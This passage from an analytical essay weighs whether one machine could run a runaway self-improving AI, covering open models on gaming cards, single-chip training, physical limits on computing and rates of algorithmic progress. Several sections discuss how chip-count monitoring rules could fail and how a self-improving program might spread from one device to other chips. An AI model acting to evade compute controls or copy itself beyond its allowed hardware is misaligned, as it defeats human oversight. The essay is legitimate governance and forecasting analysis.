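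Only the first row gives a time short enough to be useful, and it assumes an algorithm that nobody has. The calculation treats a human childhood as a training run. A child's brain does about as much computation each year as an adult's, so Byrnes estimates that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of engineering. For present-day AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky suggested the ratio might be several hundred million. One reason for the difference is that people learn from far less material. The commenter who raised the bandwidth problem estimates that GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person takes in. No known program learns as much as a child does from so little material. The five-year figure therefore applies only if someone finds such a program, and that discovery is a large part of what premise 2 has to establish.

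Five years is also slow for an intelligence explosion. If every new version had to learn from scratch, a device would produce only two new versions in a decade. To go faster, it would have to pass what it had learned from one version to the next, or find a learning method that needs less computation than the brain's.

### What one machine can run now

A device can start with a downloaded open model, whose internal numbers the developer has published, instead of training its first AI itself. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models anywhere from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's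 o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real gap may be longer. A likely example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It scored 61% on the science questions, about twice GPT-4's score in 2023, but 52% on a broader test of knowledge, lower than a Google model from the year before. A small model can excel at one kind of question and do poorly on others, and research requires many abilities at once.

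The gap looked similar in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released that February, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI lists it as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion internal numbers, which would fit on a gaming graphics card if each were stored in half a byte. Its score lies between those of two leading models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February) and o3 (147.3, April), so it was about 10 to 12 months behind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 156.6. Qwen's score is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 141 to 151.

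The best open models of any size were closer to the frontier, about four months behind it in early 2026. But these are too large for one device. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Open Models Are Catching Frontier AI*, a post by ZimaSpace, which sells home servers. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill eight B200s. Small models may catch up with today's large ones. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models when he spoke. This is one speaker's forecast, which he called conservative.

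If a lag of about a year persists, premise 1 may well come true, because a single device should be able to run a research-capable AI perhaps a year after a similar AI runs in a data centre. By then, the company with the data centre will have had many copies of its own AI doing research for a year. The evidence that supports premise 1 therefore also makes premise 6, that the device outruns everyone else, harder to believe.

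### Training a large model on one chip

A device has to do some training of its own to improve its downloaded model, and the first obstacle is memory. The usual training method takes at least 12 bytes for each of the model's internal numbers: 2 for the number itself, 2 for the direction in which to change it, and 8 for running averages that steady the changes. A model with 70 billion of these numbers needs at least 840 gigabytes, several times what any single chip holds.

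*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by keeping everything in the computer's main memory, which is slower but much cheaper. A model's layers run one after another, so MegaTrain copies one layer to the chip, does the arithmetic, frees the space and moves on to the next. While the chip works on one layer, the computer sends the next. Without this overlap, speed fell by 31%. The changes to the model's numbers go back to main memory, where the ordinary processor applies them.

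With one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 1.5 terabytes of main memory, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model. On Nvidia's GH200, they reached about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with a 7-billion-parameter model and over 2.5 × 10¹⁴ with a 32-billion-parameter one. They reached their highest speed, 4.07 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, with extremely long texts. This is about the speed of the device in the table above. Even an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, could train a 14-billion-parameter model, though at only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 341 word fragments a second. That machine had 251 gigabytes of main memory, far more than most gaming PCs.

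Ten trillion fragments, a typical amount of training text for a modern model, would take over 900 years to process at 341 fragments a second. The GH200 would need about a century for the same model. MegaTrain lets the training fit on one chip but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so companies still use thousands of chips to train large models from scratch. *MegaScale* (2024), by engineers at ByteDance and Peking University, describes a system that trained a model of 175 billion numbers on 12,288 chips and kept them at 55% of full speed. MegaTrain kept one A100, an older data-centre chip, at about 41%.

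Yuan and colleagues consider a different use, adjusting a model that somebody else has already trained. In their test, a model with 14 billion parameters answered 38% of a set of maths problems correctly, and 93% after training on about 276,500 similar problems. If each problem and its answer come to 300 word fragments, one pass through all of them would take the gaming card about three days and the GH200 about seven hours. A single device could do a good deal of this kind of self-improvement, and a program that starts on one device and spreads might need nothing more. If the process stays on one device, the outcome depends on whether adjustments can keep making the AI better at research or it soon has to train a new model from scratch.

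### Rules that count chips

Most proposals to control AI through hardware are based on the assumption that dangerous work needs many chips. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement. It would require monitoring of any linked group of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2023. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at full speed. This threshold is extremely low by industry standards, but almost every machine that counts as a device here would fall below it.

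Whether the chip limit is low enough depends on which estimate is right. A group of chips just under the limit could run 16 copies of a human-level AI on Carlsmith's best guess and 160 on Byrnes's figure, if it had enough memory. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same chips could not run even one copy at human speed. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take about a century to train GPT-4, so the limit works well against present methods. Training the brain-like learner in the table would take them under four months. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient AI methods, and that restriction is necessary because a single discovery of that kind would make the chip limit useless.

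Byrnes doubts that hardware rules would work even if training stayed expensive. He expects the trained weights of any human-level AI to leak eventually, after which people could run and adjust it cheaply. He notes that Nvidia had sold around 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. Epoch AI, drawing on its data on open models, makes the similar but milder point that whatever runs on a personal computer is available to billions of people.

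Defenders of such rules can argue that larger machines will always run more capable AI, so well-run projects with data centres could stay ahead of anyone with a gaming PC. Byrnes is unconvinced because some dangers depend on what an AI can do, regardless of how capable its rivals are. An AI that could design a pandemic would be dangerous even if a better one existed, unless someone used the better one to build defences in time. He compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments have failed to ban despite having far more resources than the laboratories doing it.

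## Physical limits on computing and miniaturisation

A rule that exempts small groups of chips works only while such groups stay weak, so it matters how powerful a single device could become. Physics limits how much any object can compute with a given amount of energy, mass and space, but these limits are so high that they rule out very little. Chipmakers reach engineering limits much sooner, though even those allow a future device to be far faster than today's.

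### The heat from erasing a bit

The fundamental limit closest to present machines concerns heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, which is a single 0 or 1:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. In a warm room, at 300 kelvin, the minimum energy is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

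The heat appears because physical processes never fully destroy information. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the record of its old value ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, explains that only logical operations that lose information have to give off heat. The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that all of them do. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output, and in principle the operation need not give off heat. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, so AND loses information and must give off heat.

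At room temperature, a device that draws 700 watts could erase at most about 2.4 × 10²³ bits a second, because erasing each bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Comparing this limit with a real chip requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume ten. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses at least 8, and they add two for the intermediate steps. On that assumption, the device could do at most 2.4 × 10²² FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 also draws 700 watts and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit is about 12 million times (seven orders of magnitude) higher.

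Ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, most of which lose information. With 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 120,000, which is still very large.

Cooling the machine would not save energy overall. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back out into the warm room. Reversible computing is more promising. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only operations that lose no information. Such a machine would still have to erase its errors, but no law of physics would require it to give off heat for the calculation itself. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. But Cannell (2023)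 points out in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the circuits are slower, larger, more complicated and more sensitive to noise, and that nobody has found a good way to synchronise their parts.

### Energy, mass and size

Quantum mechanics limits speed as well. To perform an operation, a system has to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most

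2E/πħ operations a second

A computer can perform at most about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy available to it. Spreading the energy over more parts doesn't raise the total, since each part then works more slowly.

Quantum mechanics sets a much looser limit than Landauer's. A 700-watt chip takes in 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ joules during each half-nanosecond clock cycle. Even if only that much energy were at work at any moment, the quantum limit would allow 2 × 10²⁷ operations a second, nearly 10,000 times the number of bits the chip could erase per second under Landauer's limit.

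The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit based on mass in the 1960s. He treated all of an object's mass m as energy, using Einstein's mc², and divided it by Planck's constant h, which is 2π times ħ. The result is 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. The Margolus–Levitin formula gives exactly four times as much. According to Lloyd, critics have said that Bremermann's argument misinterprets the uncertainty principle, so the newer formula is safer to use.

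The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A B200's memory holds about 1.5 × 10¹². Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. It would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

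Light travels about 3 centimetres in a tenth of a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. A processor needs at least a fifth of a nanosecond to send a signal to another 3 centimetres away and get a reply. Between opposite ends of a data centre 300 metres long, the same exchange takes at least two microseconds, 10,000 times as long. The speed of light is the one fundamental limit that favours a small machine, and it matters most for work in which each step has to wait for the previous one.

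### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". It would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second and store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal takes to cross the machine, so nearly all the work would have to run in parallel.

No one could build the laptop Lloyd describes. To reach its maximum speed, it would have to convert its entire mass into energy, turning its memory into a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Errors are just as serious a problem. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the machine would have to shed the errors as heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

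Lloyd also describes a milder version made of ordinary matter. It stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, about 10²⁵ in a kilogram, and does 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Small quantum computers already store bits on single nuclei, so this is less fanciful than a litre of plasma. But it is still far from practical, because on 700 watts Landauer's limit would let the machine erase only one bit for every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Its computing would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible and almost free of errors. Reading even 10²³ bits of its memory at a trillion bits a second would also take thousands of years.

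Given these figures, nobody can rule out a one-device explosion by claiming that a small object lacks the physical capacity for great intelligence. The figures are little help in predicting what a device might do this century.

### Why ordinary chips stop sooner

Chips have improved mainly because transistors, the tiny switches inside them, have shrunk. Graphics chips have doubled in speed roughly every two years, mostly because of smaller transistors and more processing cores, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*. The part of a modern transistor that turns the current on and off is roughly 15 nanometres long, or about 60 silicon atoms. (The "3 nanometres" in the name of a manufacturing process is a marketing label.) Halving that length a few more times would reduce it to a handful of atoms.

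Leakage becomes a problem before that, because electrons can tunnel through a barrier if it is thin enough. By the mid-2000s, the insulating layer in a transistor was about five atoms thick, and so much current leaked through it that chipmakers had to change the material.

Heat causes another kind of leakage, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through a transistor that is off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the voltage at which a transistor switches on increases this leakage about tenfold. Designers once cut the voltage with every new generation, which kept the heat per square centimetre roughly constant as they packed in more transistors. Since the mid-2000s they have had little room to cut it further, which is the main reason processor clocks have stayed at a few gigahertz and chips have run hotter.

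An H100 gives off 700 watts of heat from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Stacking layers of transistors would fit more of them into the same space, but the heat from the inner layers would have to pass through the outer ones.

Chip area is also limited. Manufacturers print each chip by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle, and their machines can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. Anderson (2026) points out in *The Reticle Limit* that the chip in Nvidia's RTX 5090 already covers about 750 square millimetres. To go beyond the limit, a company has to join several pieces of silicon, as Nvidia does with the B200. Anderson argues that the hardware in a recent generation of AI chips, marketed as 30 times better than the last, improved by only 47%.

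### How much room is left

Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Davidson and colleagues adopt this figure, about two orders of magnitude, as the gain still possible within the current paradigm. They estimate a gain of about six orders of magnitude in total for new kinds of chips that approach Landauer's limit. They start from 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which fits the newest chips doing very low-precision arithmetic. They call their work a rough research note and warn that progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

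The difference between these two estimates is crucial for a single device. A device 200 times as fast as today's would need about 8 years to train GPT-4 instead of 1,600. It would have the computing power of 200 B200s, while the original Colossus had that of about 50,000. A one-kilowatt device at Landauer's limit, assuming ten erasures per FLOP, would be more than a hundred times as fast as Colossus was in 2024. At a fifth of its full speed, it could train GPT-4 in about an hour. One machine could therefore in principle do what now takes a data centre, but only with a kind of chip that nobody knows how to make.

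The 200-fold improvement would also take time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If energy efficiency grew as fast, the improvement would take 13 years. AI might speed up chip design, but data centres could use the faster chips too.

### Getting data to the processor

Most computers keep memory and processor separate, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture, so they have to move data between the two. Moving a byte from the memory beside a modern AI chip takes very roughly a hundred times as much energy as doing one operation on it. A brain avoids much of this movement because its synapses both store information and help process it.

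In recent AI chips, memory bandwidth has grown in step with arithmetic speed. *token economics* (2026) compares the two in Nvidia's data-centre chips from the A100 to the new Rubin, and the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth stays near 300. Memory is still a bottleneck in these chips, but the gap has stopped widening. For decades before that, processors sped up much faster than memory did, and people in the field often say that memory is still falling behind.

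A chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so it must run about 300 copies of a model side by side to work at full speed. If the model uses only an eighth of its parameters at each step, the chip must run 2,400 copies. A device could therefore use its full speed for research only if the work could be divided among that many copies.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a single copy of a program can run, even on the newest chips. *AI Hardware Economics* (2026) calculates that a Rubin chip takes about 15 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes of memory once, so a program that needed all of that memory for every step could run at most about 70 steps a second.

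Putting the memory on the processor itself would help, but it is hard to fit enough. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) shows that a fairly small model with 7 billion internal numbers has to read about 14.2 gigabytes for each word fragment. The fast memory on a typical processor holds only tens of megabytes, and it takes up a lot of space because each bit usually needs six transistors. Several start-ups tried to build AI chips with far more of it, and *memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in ai* concludes that much of the money was wasted. That now looks too harsh, because Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, that runs language models very fast. But the machine draws more than 20 kilowatts, which makes it harder to hide.

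### Dettmers against Fu

In late 2025, two researchers who specialise in making AI run efficiently disagreed in public about how much these limits matter. One was Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces a passage from his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in which he complains that people treat superintelligence as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical". He discussed the essay on The MAD Podcast in January 2026. The notes for that episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), list his main points as diminishing returns, the resources needed to move data and the claim that graphics chips will no longer improve meaningfully.

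Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. He argues that better software could get much more from existing hardware, because large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic speed and inference often uses less than 10%. Chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which need less memory and energy. The models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips can do.

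Fu's answer is stronger for the industry than for one device. A single machine gains nothing from clusters of 100,000 chips. Going from 20% to full use would give at most a fivefold speed-up, and the gain on one chip may be smaller, because Yuan and colleagues already kept a single A100 at 41% in training. The memory bottleneck partly causes low use during inference, and a program can avoid it only by doing many things at once. All of these gains can happen only once, so they could help a program through its first rounds of self-improvement but could not sustain a long series of doublings.

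Dettmers's later work is more encouraging for the one-device view than his essay. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) announced software that stores a model's weights (its internal numbers) in 1.5 bits each instead of the usual 16. A model with 125 billion weights then takes up about 23 gigabytes and runs on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. The model also runs faster because there is less data to fetch. On a Mac, a model with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time, produced 450 word fragments a second.

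Dettmers also describes a research system that runs entirely on local machines without Internet access. He asked it to choose a new problem in bioinformatics, a field he doesn't know well. In about two hours, he says, it developed the best simple method in the literature and found faults in the data researchers use to test such methods, though it did not match the best overall results. This is his own account of one trial, and the problem was not in AI research. It still suggests that a device can do useful research even if he is right that chips have almost stopped improving. Yet storing numbers in fewer bits is another gain that soon runs out, since going from 1.5 bits to 1 would save only another third.

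### Is the brain already near the limit?

If the human brain computes about as efficiently as any practical machine could, a small device might have little room to outperform it. Cannell makes this argument against Yudkowsky, who had claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would cut this to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 35 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a synaptic operation involves more than one bit, and erasing a bit reliably takes more than the minimum energy. Cannell concludes that only a reversible computer could reach Yudkowsky's figure.

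He accepts that the brain is orders of magnitude away from the thermodynamic limit. But he claims it is close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that a designer could improve one feature, such as speed, only by giving up another, such as low power use.

A device doesn't need to use as little power as the brain. It can draw a kilowatt from a wall socket, a hundred times what Cannell allows for the brain. By his estimate, an ordinary chip would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match the brain, partly because it can't skip inactive connections as the brain does. This is ten times Carlsmith's best guess, and by this measure a B200 equals only a fifth of a brain. But if chips became 200 times as energy-efficient as a B200, a one-kilowatt device would equal about 40 brains. Cannell's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against a small machine today than against one built when the present technology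 reaches its limits.

Others reply that machines have an advantage in speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match one neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This calculation covers how long a chain of steps takes, but not how many chains have to run at once. Doing a whole brain's work at 10,000 times human speed would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on Carlsmith's best guess, or about 5,000 B200s. One B200 could manage about twice human speed, if its memory could keep up.

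Yudkowsky also argues that a designer whose hardware can perform a billion sequential operations per second should need fewer operations in total than a brain, which can perform only about a hundred in sequence per second. Cannell answers that a purely serial processor leaves most of its transistors idle, and that the AI systems making the most progress are highly parallel, like the brain. His argument is stronger for present AI. But the efficiency of the brain's hardware doesn't show how many operations intelligence needs. If research has shortcuts like those chess programs use, a machine could surpass people on hardware no more efficient than a brain.

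### A ceiling does not prevent a start

Physical limits cap how far an intelligence explosion can go, but by themselves they rule one out only if the machine starts close to them. In Yudkowsky's naive calculation, the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If a physical limit stops this growth at a thousand times the starting level, about ten doublings still take place within 36 months, and the growth looks nearly the same as it would without a limit until it suddenly ends. If the limit is only four times the starting level, the process stops after two doublings, which take 27 months.

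Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that in finite systems, obstacles usually slow runaway growth long before it could become infinite, bending the curve into an S. But they say nobody knows at what point growth will slow when AI does AI research. Landauer's limit is unlikely to be the first obstacle, because it allows chips millions of times more energy-efficient than present ones.

The ceiling is much lower if the process has to stay on one device, because a device cannot shrink its own transistors. Better chips have to come from a factory, and *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog *the singularity is nearer*, puts the time to make one at three months. A program that spreads can move to other existing chips, and a company can wait for new ones. A program confined to one B200 can use lower-precision numbers or keep more of the chip busy, but it cannot raise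 the chip's peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

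## How far better software can take a fixed machine

If a device can't change its chips, all its progress has to come from software, as premise 2 assumes. Software in other parts of computing has improved enough to make this believable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so nearly twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits and retrained it in 2022 with modern methods, without making it larger. It made 60% fewer errors, but it could still only read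 digits.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Researchers often multiply the computation by the gain in efficiency and call the result "effective compute". A device that does 10²¹ FLOP with software ten times as efficient as last year's has 10²² FLOP of effective compute by last year's standard.

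In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of software progress, using programs that recognise objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the best program of 2012 fell by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year. They thought this might greatly understate progress because it leaves out abilities that no program had in 2012, and the old methods might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach them.

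For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is how many internal numbers the model has, D is how much text it trains on, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The paper then lets each internal number and each piece of text count for more every year, and works out how fast this value had to grow to fit the results. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which is a roughly threefold reduction each year.

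The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study calls this objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

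A simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the training run that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and draw a line through those runs. This needs fewer assumptions, but each line may be based on only a few models.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that an old model could be compared with a new one even if the two had never taken the same test. Its main estimate of the gain in efficiency was about 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50× across model families. Two other analyses of the data gave 10× and 20×.

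Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, got higher figures for 2023 to 2025 by fitting trend lines to the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he reports a median of 16× a year across capability levels and a weighted average of nearly 60×. Individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. Scher is cautious about the average, and he expected 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×.

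These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The later estimates also include some gains from what developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Scher also measured how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

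Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected under Scher's post that developers are more likely to tune newer models for the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. He added that models that reason at length use more computation when they run, so savings in training can hide greater use later. He first thought that the result depended mainly on two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so Shah withdrew that claim. Shah's own forecast implied a fall of about 13× in a year for one level of capability, close to what Scher expected.

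A device could improve at these fast rates while catching up, because it could learn from better models that others had published. It would lose that source of progress once it passed the best model it could copy from. Scher's figures are therefore much stronger evidence that a small machine can follow the leaders at some distance than that it could overtake them.

The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of a 10× efficiency gain a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, but also explains why the figure looks suspicious. GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Much of the gain may have come from better training data, or from using a few good methods at ever larger scale. If scale was the reason, a machine that cannot grow would benefit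 less from better software.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models until about 2017, with the Transformer, which nearly all leading models have used since.

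They first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM, gave 21.7×, but the measured combined gain was 7.9× because some improvements overlapped.

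In experiments with models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (internal numbers), the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a better one. By contrast, Transformers with and without the smaller, newer refinements improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so those refinements seem to give about the same benefit at any size.

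Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divided computation between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than tested, how much computation this saves at each scale.

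Extending all these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, gives gains of 352× from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7× from the correction and 2.6× from the smaller refinements, for a total of about 3,360×. The rate of 3× a year compounds to about 22,000× over the same period, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, progress over the whole period could be as little as 20×. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years, would have given 32× in ten years.

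Measured progress may continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same methods, each with more computation than the last. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all compared with a plain Transformer. The second comparison is the relevant one for a device that already uses a Transformer and can't increase its computation.

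A device has more compute than the small models in these experiments used. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it does about 10²¹ FLOP in a month. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between the figures for 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a gain of over 1,000× at that amount of compute. But the device gets this gain by starting with today's methods, so its later progress has to come from methods that nobody has found yet.

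Other researchers take the result seriously but doubt the exact figures. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures depend on the trends holding over about five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data and left out most of what happens after the main stage of training. Epoch AI adds that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

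*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of scale dependence. If C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation, then

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is fixed at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows too. A device in this position would soon stop gaining capability, however much its software improved.

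A more hopeful explanation in the same work is that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were buying more chips every year. A researcher who expected to only ever have one machine would look for methods that suit one machine. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since few people have had a strong reason to look.

If scale dependence is real, some forecasts of a software-driven explosion start from a wrong assumption. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited algorithms with only 5% to 40% of the gains in language models up to 2023. If larger budgets produced part of the efficiency gain, the share that researchers could repeat on fixed hardware is smaller still.

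### What progress looks like at a fixed size

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress with computation held constant. They took a published training method and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with various combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the device about seven hours. At that size, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest method and data together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in all.

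The models answered fairly easy questions, and different tests might have given different results. Patel and Han also think that selecting data carefully matters more for small models, because a large model has room to absorb a lot of poor text. That should help a device, but most of the gain came from choosing better pages from an existing stock of web text, and choosing from a fixed stock can improve the data only so much.

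Byrnes gives an even lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer, the 2022 correction and better data. This conflicts with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency now improves about 4× a year.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. A company that buys more chips may have trouble connecting them and so use them at 40% of full speed instead of 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5× improvement, even though the company has only recovered what it lost by growing. A single device would have no such loss to recover. Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it.

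Byrnes uses this slow progress to argue for a sudden explosion. He thinks it shows that researchers quickly get close to the best version of any one approach, so if someone found a fundamentally better one, similar to how the brain learns, people would soon make it efficient too. The one-device claim would then depend on a single large discovery, and the yearly rates would be little help in predicting when it might come.

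### A factor of 19,000

Training GPT-4 on the device would take about 1,600 years with the original methods. Training it in a month would require software about 19,000 times as efficient (1,600 × 12). If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, reaching that level would take ln(19,000) / ln(g) years.

| Gain per year | Basis for the rate | Years to reach 19,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core learning methods since 2018 | 38 |
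| 1.57× | Patel and Han, methods and data at a small scale | 22 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, main stage of training | 9 |
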